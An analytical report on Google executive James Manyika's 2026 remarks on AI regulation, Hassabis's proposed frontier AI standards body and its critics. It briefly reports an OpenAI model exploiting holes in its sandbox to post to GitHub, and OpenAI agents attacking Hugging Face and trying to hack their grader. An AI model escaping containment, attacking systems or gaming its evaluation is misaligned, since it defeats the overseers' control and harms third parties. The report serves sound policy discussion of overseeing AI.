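# James Manyika's October 2026 remarks on AI regulation, risk and jobs

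## What Manyika said and where each quotation comes from

James Manyika is a senior vice president at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He runs Google's research organisation, its Labs group and a team that works on how technology affects society. *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026), published in the Free Press Journal of Mumbai on 5 October 2026, reports on an interview he gave to Bloomberg. The article sets out three of his claims about artificial intelligence (AI): that it is too important to leave unregulated, that its capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that it will change a large share of jobs rather than eliminate them in large numbers.

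The article credits one passage to another outlet. Another passage matches an interview published in May almost word for word, and the line in the headline dates back in substance to 2020. Anyone who wants to hold Manyika to what he said in October first has to check where each passage comes from.

The article quotes Manyika directly only a few times. The claim about regulation is in quotation marks only in the headline. The body paraphrases it, then adds that oversight is a shared job for industry, government and society. On risk, the article quotes Manyika as saying that "the dangers have always been real" and that when there is any "risk of existential crises occurring, you have to take that seriously". (Researchers use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) It then quotes what Kanchwala calls his core principle: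 "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." The rest covers jobs, compares the Global South with the West, and closes with a remark about a "race to get it right".

Kanchwala does not name the Bloomberg interviewer or date the conversation, and web and news searches did not find the Bloomberg original. The Free Press Journal is therefore the only source for the remarks on risk, and it does not include the questions that prompted them.

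### Manyika's career

Manyika grew up in Zimbabwe, which was white-ruled Rhodesia until 1980, and studied engineering at the University of Zimbabwe. His undergraduate thesis was on training an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples and an early form of the technology behind today's chatbots. It became his first publication, in 1993, as he recalled in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, an interview with the technology journalist Casey Newton. A Rhodes scholarship took him to Oxford for a master's degree in mathematics and computer science and then a doctorate in AI and robotics. Gerrit De Vynck, who profiled him for the Washington Post in 2023, writes that Manyika's advisers warned him not to mention neural networks, "because no one will take you seriously." His doctoral thesis, on using AI to manage the input from a vehicle's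 different sensors, helped him become a visiting scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he worked on the Pathfinder mission to Mars.

He then left research for the consultancy McKinsey, and eventually ran its economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. There he co-wrote *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a study of automation and employment whose conclusions he still defends. He draws on this second career when he talks about jobs. He told Newton that as a computer scientist he expects rapid change, but as a labour economist he expects it to be slow and mixed.

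Google hired Manyika in January 2022 as its first senior vice president of technology and society, reporting directly to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune (2022). His job grew in April 2023, when Demis Hassabis, the head of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, took charge of Google's core AI research and Manyika received the rest of the research division, including its work on health care, climate and quantum computing. Noema's *James Manyika* gives his present title as president of Research, Labs, Technology & Society. While at Google, he has also served as vice-chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee and as co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of proposals for international governance.

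At Chatham House, the London policy institute, Manyika said that a colleague leads public affairs and that he himself only dabbles in government affairs. The colleague is presumably Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who according to De Vynck leads the lobbying and legal teams. But De Vynck also reports that Walker and Manyika were meeting politicians in the United States and abroad in 2023 to discuss AI regulation, and describes Manyika's role as part ambassador, part internal strategist. Manyika's public remarks are probably a good guide to the message Google wants governments to hear, but they are a weaker guide to what its lobbyists ask for on a particular bill.

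### The passages on jobs and on the Global South

On jobs, the Free Press Journal quotes Manyika recalling predictions, made two years earlier, that half of all jobs would be gone in two years. "Well, two years is up. Let's take a look," he says. Platformer had published the same sentences on 19 May 2026. Manyika was answering Newton's question about Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who thought all white-collar work would be automatable within 18 months, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted very high unemployment. The two versions differ only in punctuation and in whether they use "50 percent" or "50%".

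The article most likely merged two interviews and named only one of them. The October quotation matches Platformer's transcript down to the "Well", even though Platformer had edited that transcript for clarity and length. Manyika might have said it twice, since he does reuse lines, as the history of his remark on regulation shows, but people seldom repeat themselves that exactly aloud. Kanchwala also never expressly credits the jobs passage to Bloomberg, and mentions Bloomberg in the body of the article only to introduce the remarks on risk. The summary that follows the quotation, with some jobs shrinking, others growing and a large share changing, is the answer Manyika gave Newton in May.

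If so, Manyika made the jobs claim in May 2026, and the two years he referred to began in the spring of 2024. The Free Press Journal also left out the next sentence, in which he offered to bet against anyone making the same prediction for the following two years. That sentence adds a forecast, which could be proved wrong by May 2028, to a claim that was otherwise only about the past.

Kanchwala traces the comparison between regions to a Semafor event on 22 September 2026, where Manyika called the Global South "a little bit more optimistic" about AI. Capelouto (2026) reported the remark the same day in *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*. Manyika's examples there were also disease diagnostics and language translation. He had already written about optimism in the Global South in a January 2024 commentary for Fortune (Manyika (2024), in *Google's SVP of research,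 technology and society*). In May 2026 he told Newton that his impression came from the UN body's dealings with some 190 countries, during which he had found Western Europe and the United States "probably the most negative".

The figures given with this passage vary in quality. Manyika has been citing the number of languages in Google Translate, now 300, for some time. It was 260 when Reynolds (2025), in *Google's James Manyika says AI is already being 'democratised'*, interviewed him in Davos for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The claim that a Google system forecast Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 83 per cent accuracy is harder to use, because Kanchwala hedges it with "reportedly" and does not explain what the percentage measures. Outbreaks are rare, so a worthless system that forecast "no outbreak" for every district every week could score higher than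 83 per cent.

### "Too important not to regulate"

The sentence in the headline is a company line that Manyika did not coin. Pichai used an early form of it in the Financial Times in January 2020, a month after becoming chief executive of Alphabet. He wrote that "artificial intelligence needs to be regulated. It is too important not to," and added that the only question was how to approach it. 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (2020) reproduced the passage.

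That last clause attracted suspicion at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) observed that embracing regulation had become fashionable among Silicon Valley executives, "As long as the rules are written on their terms." TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) likened the article to a pre-emptive strike. Both were reading motives into a general statement, which are hard to check, but they had noticed that the sentence endorses regulation without supporting any specific rule.

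By March 2023, Pichai had added a second half to the phrase. Thousands of researchers and technologists had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree. Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai, in reply, accepted regulation but not the pause. He said AI was too important an area not to regulate and "also too important an area not to regulate well." Two months later he wrote in the Financial Times again, and Fortune (2023) quoted the wording that lasted, "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well."

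From there it spread through the company. Walker used the full sentence in a speech in Brussels, according to The Washington Times. Michaela Browning, speaking for Google in a conversation kept in the transcript archive SayIt, gave the first half and credited it to "our CEO". When Manyika used both halves in Davos in January 2025, he acknowledged that the line was a shared one, introducing it to Reynolds with "We've said multiple times".

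Manyika explained the second half most fully in Delhi on 18 February 2026, at a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The date comes from live coverage by NDTV (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had warned there that perhaps only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would move world leaders to act on AI safety. Asked about this, Manyika called Russell's concerns "very important" and repeated the sentence. NDTV's *Need To Be Bold And Responsible* reports that he then argued for a "two-sided view" of regulation. He said rules must address complexity and risk, but should also enable innovation and "not limit possibilities".

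The second side rests on an idea he calls "missed use", the harm of going without a technology that would have helped. He told Newton that members of the UN body, many of them from the Global South, had insisted on listing it beside misuse among the risks of AI, and that it went into the recommendations. His example is a place with no access to specialist doctors, where there is no alternative to an imperfect diagnostic system. The argument is serious in medicine, but it is a weaker reason for light rules on the most capable general models, because a government can let a clinic use a tuberculosis test and still require a developer to check a new model for dangerous capabilities before release.

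The October headline quotes only the first half of the sentence. Manyika may have dropped the rest when he spoke to Bloomberg, or the newspaper may have cut it. Either way, the shorter version makes him sound keener on regulation than his earlier statements do, because it leaves out "regulate well", the phrase Google has used to express its reservations.

### The remarks on risk

Manyika had also talked about existential risk before the article. In a May interview with Marketplace (2023), days after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers, he said that such concerns had to be taken seriously and expressed doubts about a pause. Later that month, he and hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence public statement on extinction. The statement, quoted by Futurism, calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside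 pandemics and nuclear war.

De Vynck's profile paraphrases this as a warning that AI poses a risk of extinction on a par with those two dangers, which is a little stronger than the text. The signatories ranked the risk as a priority, but they did not estimate the probability of extinction or say that AI was as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Still, by signing, Manyika, a senior executive, endorsed the view that his industry's product might end humanity. That went further than his October remark, which was only that one must take such a risk seriously if there is one.

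The closing remark in the Free Press Journal, that the contest is "a race to get it right", also reworks old material. In May 2023 Manyika resisted the word "race" altogether. In Marketplace's *Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI* (2023), he was already speaking of getting AI right as a collective effort that needs governments.

The remaining sentence, about capability and risk management, uses familiar vocabulary. Manyika has paired "risks" and "complexities" in his remarks since at least the Fortune commentary of 2024. The comparison of speeds is new. He earlier described risk as something to attend to while the work went ahead, and "bold and responsible", the slogan he helped devise for Google in 2023, presented boldness and responsibility as compatible by definition. "Should not outrun" sets a condition that a developer can fail to meet. Taken literally, it means that when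 safety work falls behind, either safety work must speed up or development must slow down, and slowing down is close to what he had doubts about in 2023.

The Free Press Journal reports no comment from Manyika on who would decide that capability had pulled ahead, how they would measure it, or what a company would then have to do. Only three months earlier, though, Hassabis had proposed a standards body to set and check technical rules for the industry.

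## Google's case for regulating AI

Google's leaders hold that AI is too dangerous for companies to be left to regulate themselves, but that governments should not stifle it because it is so useful. Manyika has tended to stress the harm a badly made rule would do, while Hassabis has designed an institution that he thinks could manage the dangers without that harm. Combined, their argument is roughly that the risks are real and growing, governments lack the staff to judge them, and no company can risk slowing down alone. The industry therefore needs a shared oversight body with expert staff and the backing of the state.

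### What regulating "well" means

The list of harms that Google wants governments to address has grown. In January 2020 Pichai's examples were deepfakes and the "nefarious uses of facial recognition" (Landi, 2020, *AI must be regulated, Google CEO says*). At Chatham House in December 2024, Manyika listed systems that make things up, people who misuse them (anyone from "two people in a garage" to a government), upheaval in work and education, and loss of control over AI itself. He did not think that anyone was close to losing control, but he said that even a 0.0001 per cent chance of it, one in a million, would be reason to work on the problem now. He invoked the precautionary principle, which usually means holding an activity back until someone has shown it to be safe, but he used it more mildly, as a reason to start the research early.

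Someone in the online audience asked whether anyone should believe technology moguls who say they would welcome regulation. Manyika replied that he could not speak for the whole industry. For Google, he said that rules should limit harm and leave room for the benefits, an answer he later repeated in Delhi. This is a loose test for legislation. Nearly every rule prevents some harm and blocks some benefit, so two people who accept the test can still disagree about any bill.

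In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, Walker (2024) wanted regulators to judge what AI systems produce rather than the science behind them, and to fill gaps in existing law instead of duplicating it. He wanted each agency to handle AI in the industry it already knew, pointing out that the United States has no "Department of Engines". He asked for intervention "at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitors".

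Two years later, Google partly changed its position. Its white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, keeps the old approach for everyday products such as chatbots. For frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, Google now wants a new national organisation to check developers' safety practices before a public release. Its stated reason is recent progress in what models can do in cybersecurity and biology. By proposing these checks, Google concedes that waiting for actual harm is a bad plan when a model could help someone attack a power grid.

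### Missed use

"Missed use" has a more exact meaning in the UN report than in Manyika's interviews. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by his 39-member UN advisory body, defines it as "failing to take advantage of and share AI-related benefits" and attributes it to a lack of trust, gaps in capacity and ineffective governance. The report also lists "underuse of AI" among the economic risks, alongside concentration of power and dependence on other people's technology.

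Manyika's best example is tuberculosis. He said at Chatham House that in most of the world 30 to 40 per cent of people with the disease go undiagnosed because they live where nobody has the means to test them properly. Google had worked on an AI tool for diagnosing it, first in Zambia and then in India. Manyika told Platformer that when people say AI is not good enough for such work, he asks "compared to what?" A patient at Stanford's hospital could see a specialist instead, but a patient in a district without specialists would get no diagnosis at all. On Manyika's figures, a tool that caught only half of the undiagnosed cases would find another 150 to 200 patients for every 1,000 people with tuberculosis, even if it were much worse than a good radiologist.

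Comparing the tool with "nothing" is sound only if the clinic would otherwise get nothing. A health ministry might instead spend the money on nurses or laboratory equipment, and the tool would have to do more good than those. It would also have to avoid sending too many healthy people for treatment. The UN body recognised the danger of overuse, or "technosolutionism", which it listed directly below underuse. Its members wanted experts in each field to check claims about AI's benefits rigorously.

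The UN body also drew a different lesson from missed use than Manyika, who cites it to explain why rules should leave room for innovation. The body counted poor governance among the causes of missed use, and warned that AI's benefits might reach only a few people, or never arrive, if governments left the technology ungoverned. Much of the problem is a lack of money. The report cites an analysis of AI projects meant to advance the UN's development goals, in which organisations based in low- and middle-income countries received only 10 per cent of the grants. The body proposed a global fund for AI and a network to build skills and computing capacity, among other measures.

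The UN body listed missing out on AI's benefits as one of many risks, but Google's June white paper has since called it "the greatest risk of all". The UN body's members served in a personal capacity and did not speak for their employers. Google's ranking is hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement on extinction that Manyika signed, because someone who takes seriously the possibility that AI might end humanity cannot easily rank lost benefits above it.

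### Why Manyika did not back the 2023 pause

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause only on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Manyika told Marketplace that he shared many of the signatories' concerns but said, "it's not clear to me that that's the way to address them."

Manyika gave two reasons. The first was that AI was already doing good. He said Google was sending flood alerts to 20 countries with 350 million people, and that AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would speed up the search for drugs. The second was that Google was already taking care. He said it released systems when it thought they were ready, learned from users and would correct course as it went. He added that half the world thought the company was too slow and the other half thought it was too fast, which he called a healthy tension.

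Neither reason quite answers the letter. Flood forecasts and AlphaFold did not depend on anyone training a successor to GPT-4, so a pause would not have affected either. And the signatories' complaint was precisely that each laboratory was judging its own readiness. Better objections to a pause were that a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind, and that nobody had the job of checking that laboratories complied or deciding when they could safely resume. In his 2026 plan, Hassabis tries to give someone that job.

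### Hassabis's standards body

Manyika said in October that capability should not outrun the ability to manage risk. Hassabis was blunter in July, when he described something very close to that as having already happened. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expects artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, within "a few short years". He writes that society is not giving itself the time and space it needs to get the next step right, because companies and countries are in an intense race and "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology".

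Hassabis published the essay on 14 July 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called current AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have such cyber capabilities, along with graver biological and nuclear ones. Another reason for the timing was an episode in June, when the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, which Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call". Any developer would prefer a published test to such an order, so the plan serves Google's interests as well as the public's.

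A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The standards body would choose the benchmarks and keep updating them. The rules could apply to any such model sold or released in the United States, wherever it was developed and whether or not people could download it. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Google's white paper also favors benchmarks in the long run, but suggests starting with a cruder test, which is whether training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easier to check in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger because better methods can produce a more capable model with less of it.

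Whoever sets the threshold decides which companies bear the costs. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) therefore wants the supervising government agency to set it, because established companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, had proposed a similar body in April and is one of the idea's strongest supporters, so his list of its difficulties carries some weight.

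The body would develop the tests and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. It would measure how much a model could contribute to cyberattacks, biological threats and other severe dangers. It would test agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety controls. It would also check that developers follow good practice, such as marking AI-generated images and having models write out their reasoning in words people can read.

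At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the laboratories. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer, so passing these early tests would be weaker evidence of safety. Hassabis therefore wants the body to develop its own secret tests over time and replace old ones, perhaps every quarter.

Most of the money would come from the industry. Hassabis says the sum would need to be substantial because the body would have to hire first-rate researchers and run large models at scale. Thomas says a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. He would collect the money by charging companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could use its contribution as leverage. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, points out that industry funding also suits a White House that would rather not spend taxpayers' money.

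Hassabis says least about what the government would oversee. His essay describes a "federally overseen" partnership or self-regulatory organisation but does not name the agency in charge or list its powers. He writes that the board should include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. In the Axios interview, but not in the essay, he said that independent members should hold a majority and include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thomas would prefer people with political judgement and experience of hostile oversight, whom he compares to activist investors.

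In the first phase, developers would submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and could ignore the result. Hassabis writes that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a pass could become compulsory for any frontier model deployed in the US market. He gives no date for the change and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. He also does not say what a developer could do after failing, such as fix the model and try again, or appeal. Thomas found the same gap in every proposal so far. In his version, the body would first seek a remedy with the developer. A developer that disputed the outcome could appeal to the board, then to the government supervisor, then to a federal court.

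Manyika's question about comparisons supports Hassabis's case. Compared with immediate release, a review delays a new model's benefits to the public by at most 30 days, and people lose little because they can still use the old models. They lose more only if the model fails the review, in which case something is presumably wrong with it.

A more serious gap is that the test comes just before release, and some problems start earlier. Kahn reports that an unreleased model OpenAI was testing internally spent an hour finding and exploiting holes in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post a result on the public code site GitHub. A review 30 days before launch would have come too late to prevent that. Thomas would also require models for a developer's internal use to pass safety tests.

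Hassabis writes that the body could step up its work if the situation became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". The essay gives no more detail, but the suggestion is remarkable from the head of a leading laboratory. It also addresses the main practical objection to the 2023 pause, which is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. If a common body tells all the companies to slow down together, none of them falls behind the others.

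The plan would need legal protection, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt. Foreign developers would be harder to include. The threat of losing the US market might persuade a Chinese company to submit a model for testing, but would do little to stop it from training the next one.

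The United States would start alone, but Hassabis hopes its standards would become the starting point for shared international ones. Brookings reported that at the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, he asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Google's white paper proposes reciprocity, meaning that partner countries would automatically approve a model that passed in the United States. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many national regulators already rely on the judgement of the US Food and Drug Administration. He adds that no such arrangement would stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

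The plan is in tension with the UN report that Manyika helped write. The advisory body counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that had no part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Under Hassabis's plan, those countries would still have to wait for others to write the rules, at least at first. Manyika told the Chatham House audience that people in the Global South resented being left out of such conversations.

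### The FINRA analogy

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American brokers. Funded by its members' fees, it licenses people who sell securities, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. A Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes the SEC as essentially farming out oversight to FINRA.

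"Self-regulation" is a slightly misleading name for this. Brokerages must join FINRA, and its rules have the force of law. Thomas explains that the SEC must approve new rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones. A member that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 governors who represent the public and 10 who represent the industry. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

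The comparison with AI is strongest on expertise. Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, but a private body funded by the industry could pay that much. It could also change its tests faster than an agency can change a regulation. The industry would have a reason to write strict enough rules, as long as the supervisor could otherwise impose its own. Developers would also want the body to scrutinise their rivals, since any rule burdens some developers more than others.

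But FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, whereas Thomas notes that only a handful of models on the market exceed the 10^26 threshold. If five or six companies fund a similar body for AI, its budget will depend heavily on each of them. Critics already accuse FINRA of going easy on the brokerages that fund it, and Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues that such bodies can only supplement public regulation.

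The SEC also knows brokers well enough to tell when FINRA is doing a bad job. No agency understands frontier AI that well. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to assess how useful a model is for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit in the Commerce Department with the right kind of staff. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months.

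Brokers' misconduct also does mostly financial harm, so a regulator can often put things right afterwards with fines and compensation. Fines are little use after a biological attack. A frontier body would have to catch the problem beforehand, with tests that researchers are still inventing, which is harder than checking a brokerage's books against settled rules. Another difference is that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can run it anywhere, and the most a US body could do is forbid American cloud companies and businesses to use it. Thomas admits that a determined individual would get round such a ban, though he expects it to cover most commercial use.

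Finally, FINRA's powers rest on an act of Congress, and a compulsory AI body would need one too. Google's list of precedents obscures this by including the American Medical Association alongside FINRA. State medical boards license doctors, who are free not to join the association. AI developers could likewise decline to join Hassabis's standards body in its first phase, so it would then be closer to the medical association than to FINRA.

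### Who at Google supports the plan

Google had already proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with FINRA among its models, in a white paper published on 25 June, nearly three weeks before Hassabis's essay. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, presented the proposal as the company's position. He was still doing so two weeks after Hassabis's essay, in an interview on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

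The two plans share a structure, but Google's is gentler. Hassabis wants the body to test the model, whereas Google would begin with an annual audit of the developer's procedures, to check whether they followed a safety policy the developer wrote itself, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Before releasing a new model, the developer would attest that it had followed the policy. Walker's summary calls the audits "voluntary". Developers could respond to the auditors' findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Tests of the models themselves would come later, once the FARO had set standards, and the white paper says only that developers "could" have to submit to them.

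Google's version omits the slowdown. The company instead wants the FARO's board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Google has endorsed an industry-funded body under federal supervision and may in time accept compulsory testing, but only Hassabis has endorsed the power to coordinate a slowdown. Axios called his essay a personal manifesto, and Thomas also treats it as separate from the company's paper.

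Others in the industry quickly welcomed the proposal. Kahn lists Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft among the supporters, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that Bloomberg reported within three days that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials then drafted an executive order to create the body and circulated it inside the administration, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

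Manyika does not appear to have endorsed either plan in public. His interviews with Platformer and at Chatham House took place before both, and Kanchwala's October article does not mention a standards body. Such a body would partly fit his view that industry, government and society should share oversight. Hassabis's design gives industry and government clear roles. Independent experts and open-source developers would represent society, but the essay reserves no seat for the workers, patients or users who would be affected.

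## Those who want stricter rules, fewer rules or different rule-makers

Under Hassabis's plan, a developer could at first release a model even if it failed a safety test. People who think the danger is close want the government to be able to stop the release, while those who think it is imaginary see little need for the test. Other critics object mainly to companies paying the people who examine them.

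### Slower development and binding law

The best-known critic calling for stricter rules is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of Google's main competitors. "We need to slow down," he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview broadcast in September. That statement alone could mean anything from a longer test before each release to a complete halt, but he has explained what he means in three essays since June, each asking for more than the one before.

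In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit it to a qualified outside tester. The tester would check how far the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it could automate AI research and so speed up the other dangers. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models' weights against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

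In June, Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that the law should deal with the dangers now emerging. By September he wanted to slow development itself, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved equally badly could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

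His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, like that of an employee, to its models and its training process.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

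Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies. On-site evaluators might catch problems during training that Hassabis's test just before release would miss.

In the September essay, Amodei warned that self-improving AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Three weeks later, Manyika used similar wording for his principle that capability "should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities". He may have been echoing Amodei, or the phrase may have been in circulation. Amodei followed his warning with things a company would have to do, but Kanchwala reports no such requirements from Manyika.

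On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, calls the speed limit the essay's most novel idea and notes that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training.

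He still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are large, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. That is a better objection to the letter than either of Manyika's, but it applies only while models are too weak to study. In his view, today's models are good enough, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

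Amodei's rivals have endorsed the general idea more readily than the law. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with the September essay, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The headline of a wire story three days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), added that acting on the agreement would be harder. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review when the legislative outline appeared, said Amodei's proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

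Some people think Amodei asks for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of the outline but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei's proposal depends heavily on this assumption, because if it is wrong, a slightly slower race still ends badly.

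Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI, goes further than Amodei in one respect. In a September interview, RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he already asks for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, while Amodei is keeping that comparison for a later stage. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wants society to govern AI through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, and that he regards agents that act on their own as the central threat. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) reports that in November he criticised the lack of independent oversight of AI companies and argued for public control. He told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards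 huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), that he worries society is not ready.

These demands give a general direction for legislation but not the details of a bill. Arms control works partly because inspectors can count warheads and watch the few plants that enrich uranium. Inspectors could similarly watch the largest data centres, but they would struggle to track copies of a finished model.

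Sebastian Mallaby, who recently published a book about Google DeepMind, is closer to Hassabis. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), an interview from September, he says of regulation, "The sooner, the better". He expects Europe will have to follow the United States, and he discusses how to talk to China about safety. Hassabis also wants America to go first and other countries to join later. Mallaby adds urgency, which matters because Hassabis sets no date for making his tests compulsory.

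### Lighter rules, or later ones

Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview with the magazine Quillette (Lehmann, 2026), he called the public debate "a real clown show". He also called the popular fear that machines will come alive, resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He wants the debate to concentrate on near and obvious risks, including cybersecurity and product liability.

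Kaplan is right that nobody should write a law around resentful machines, but Amodei's fear does not depend on machines feeling resentment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be conscious to do it. Kaplan compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, but he treats agents differently. So he and Amodei agree that AI-driven cyberattacks deserve attention, and Amodei also wants developers to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. They disagree about extinction and whether fear of it should shape the law.

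President Trump agreed with Kaplan about the mood around AI, if not with Kaplan's reasoning. In September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, The Times of Israel reported. Yet Amodei credits Trump's administration with an executive order that moves towards a greater role for government, and with a White House accord that encourages companies to take in embedded evaluators.

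One of the clearest statements of the economic case for waiting comes from Amodei, who accepted it for AI until recently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can collect it all. A regulator who lacks that knowledge will often write burdensome but ineffective rules. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024, researchers expected AI to become dangerous but did not know exactly how, or how best to test for it. A law written then would probably have required much pointless work and missed the worst risks.

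Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei writes that when the company set rigid requirements for future models, trivial ones were likely to take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, and the list was likely to omit serious risks. A company can rewrite its policy in a week, but Congress may need years to amend a law.

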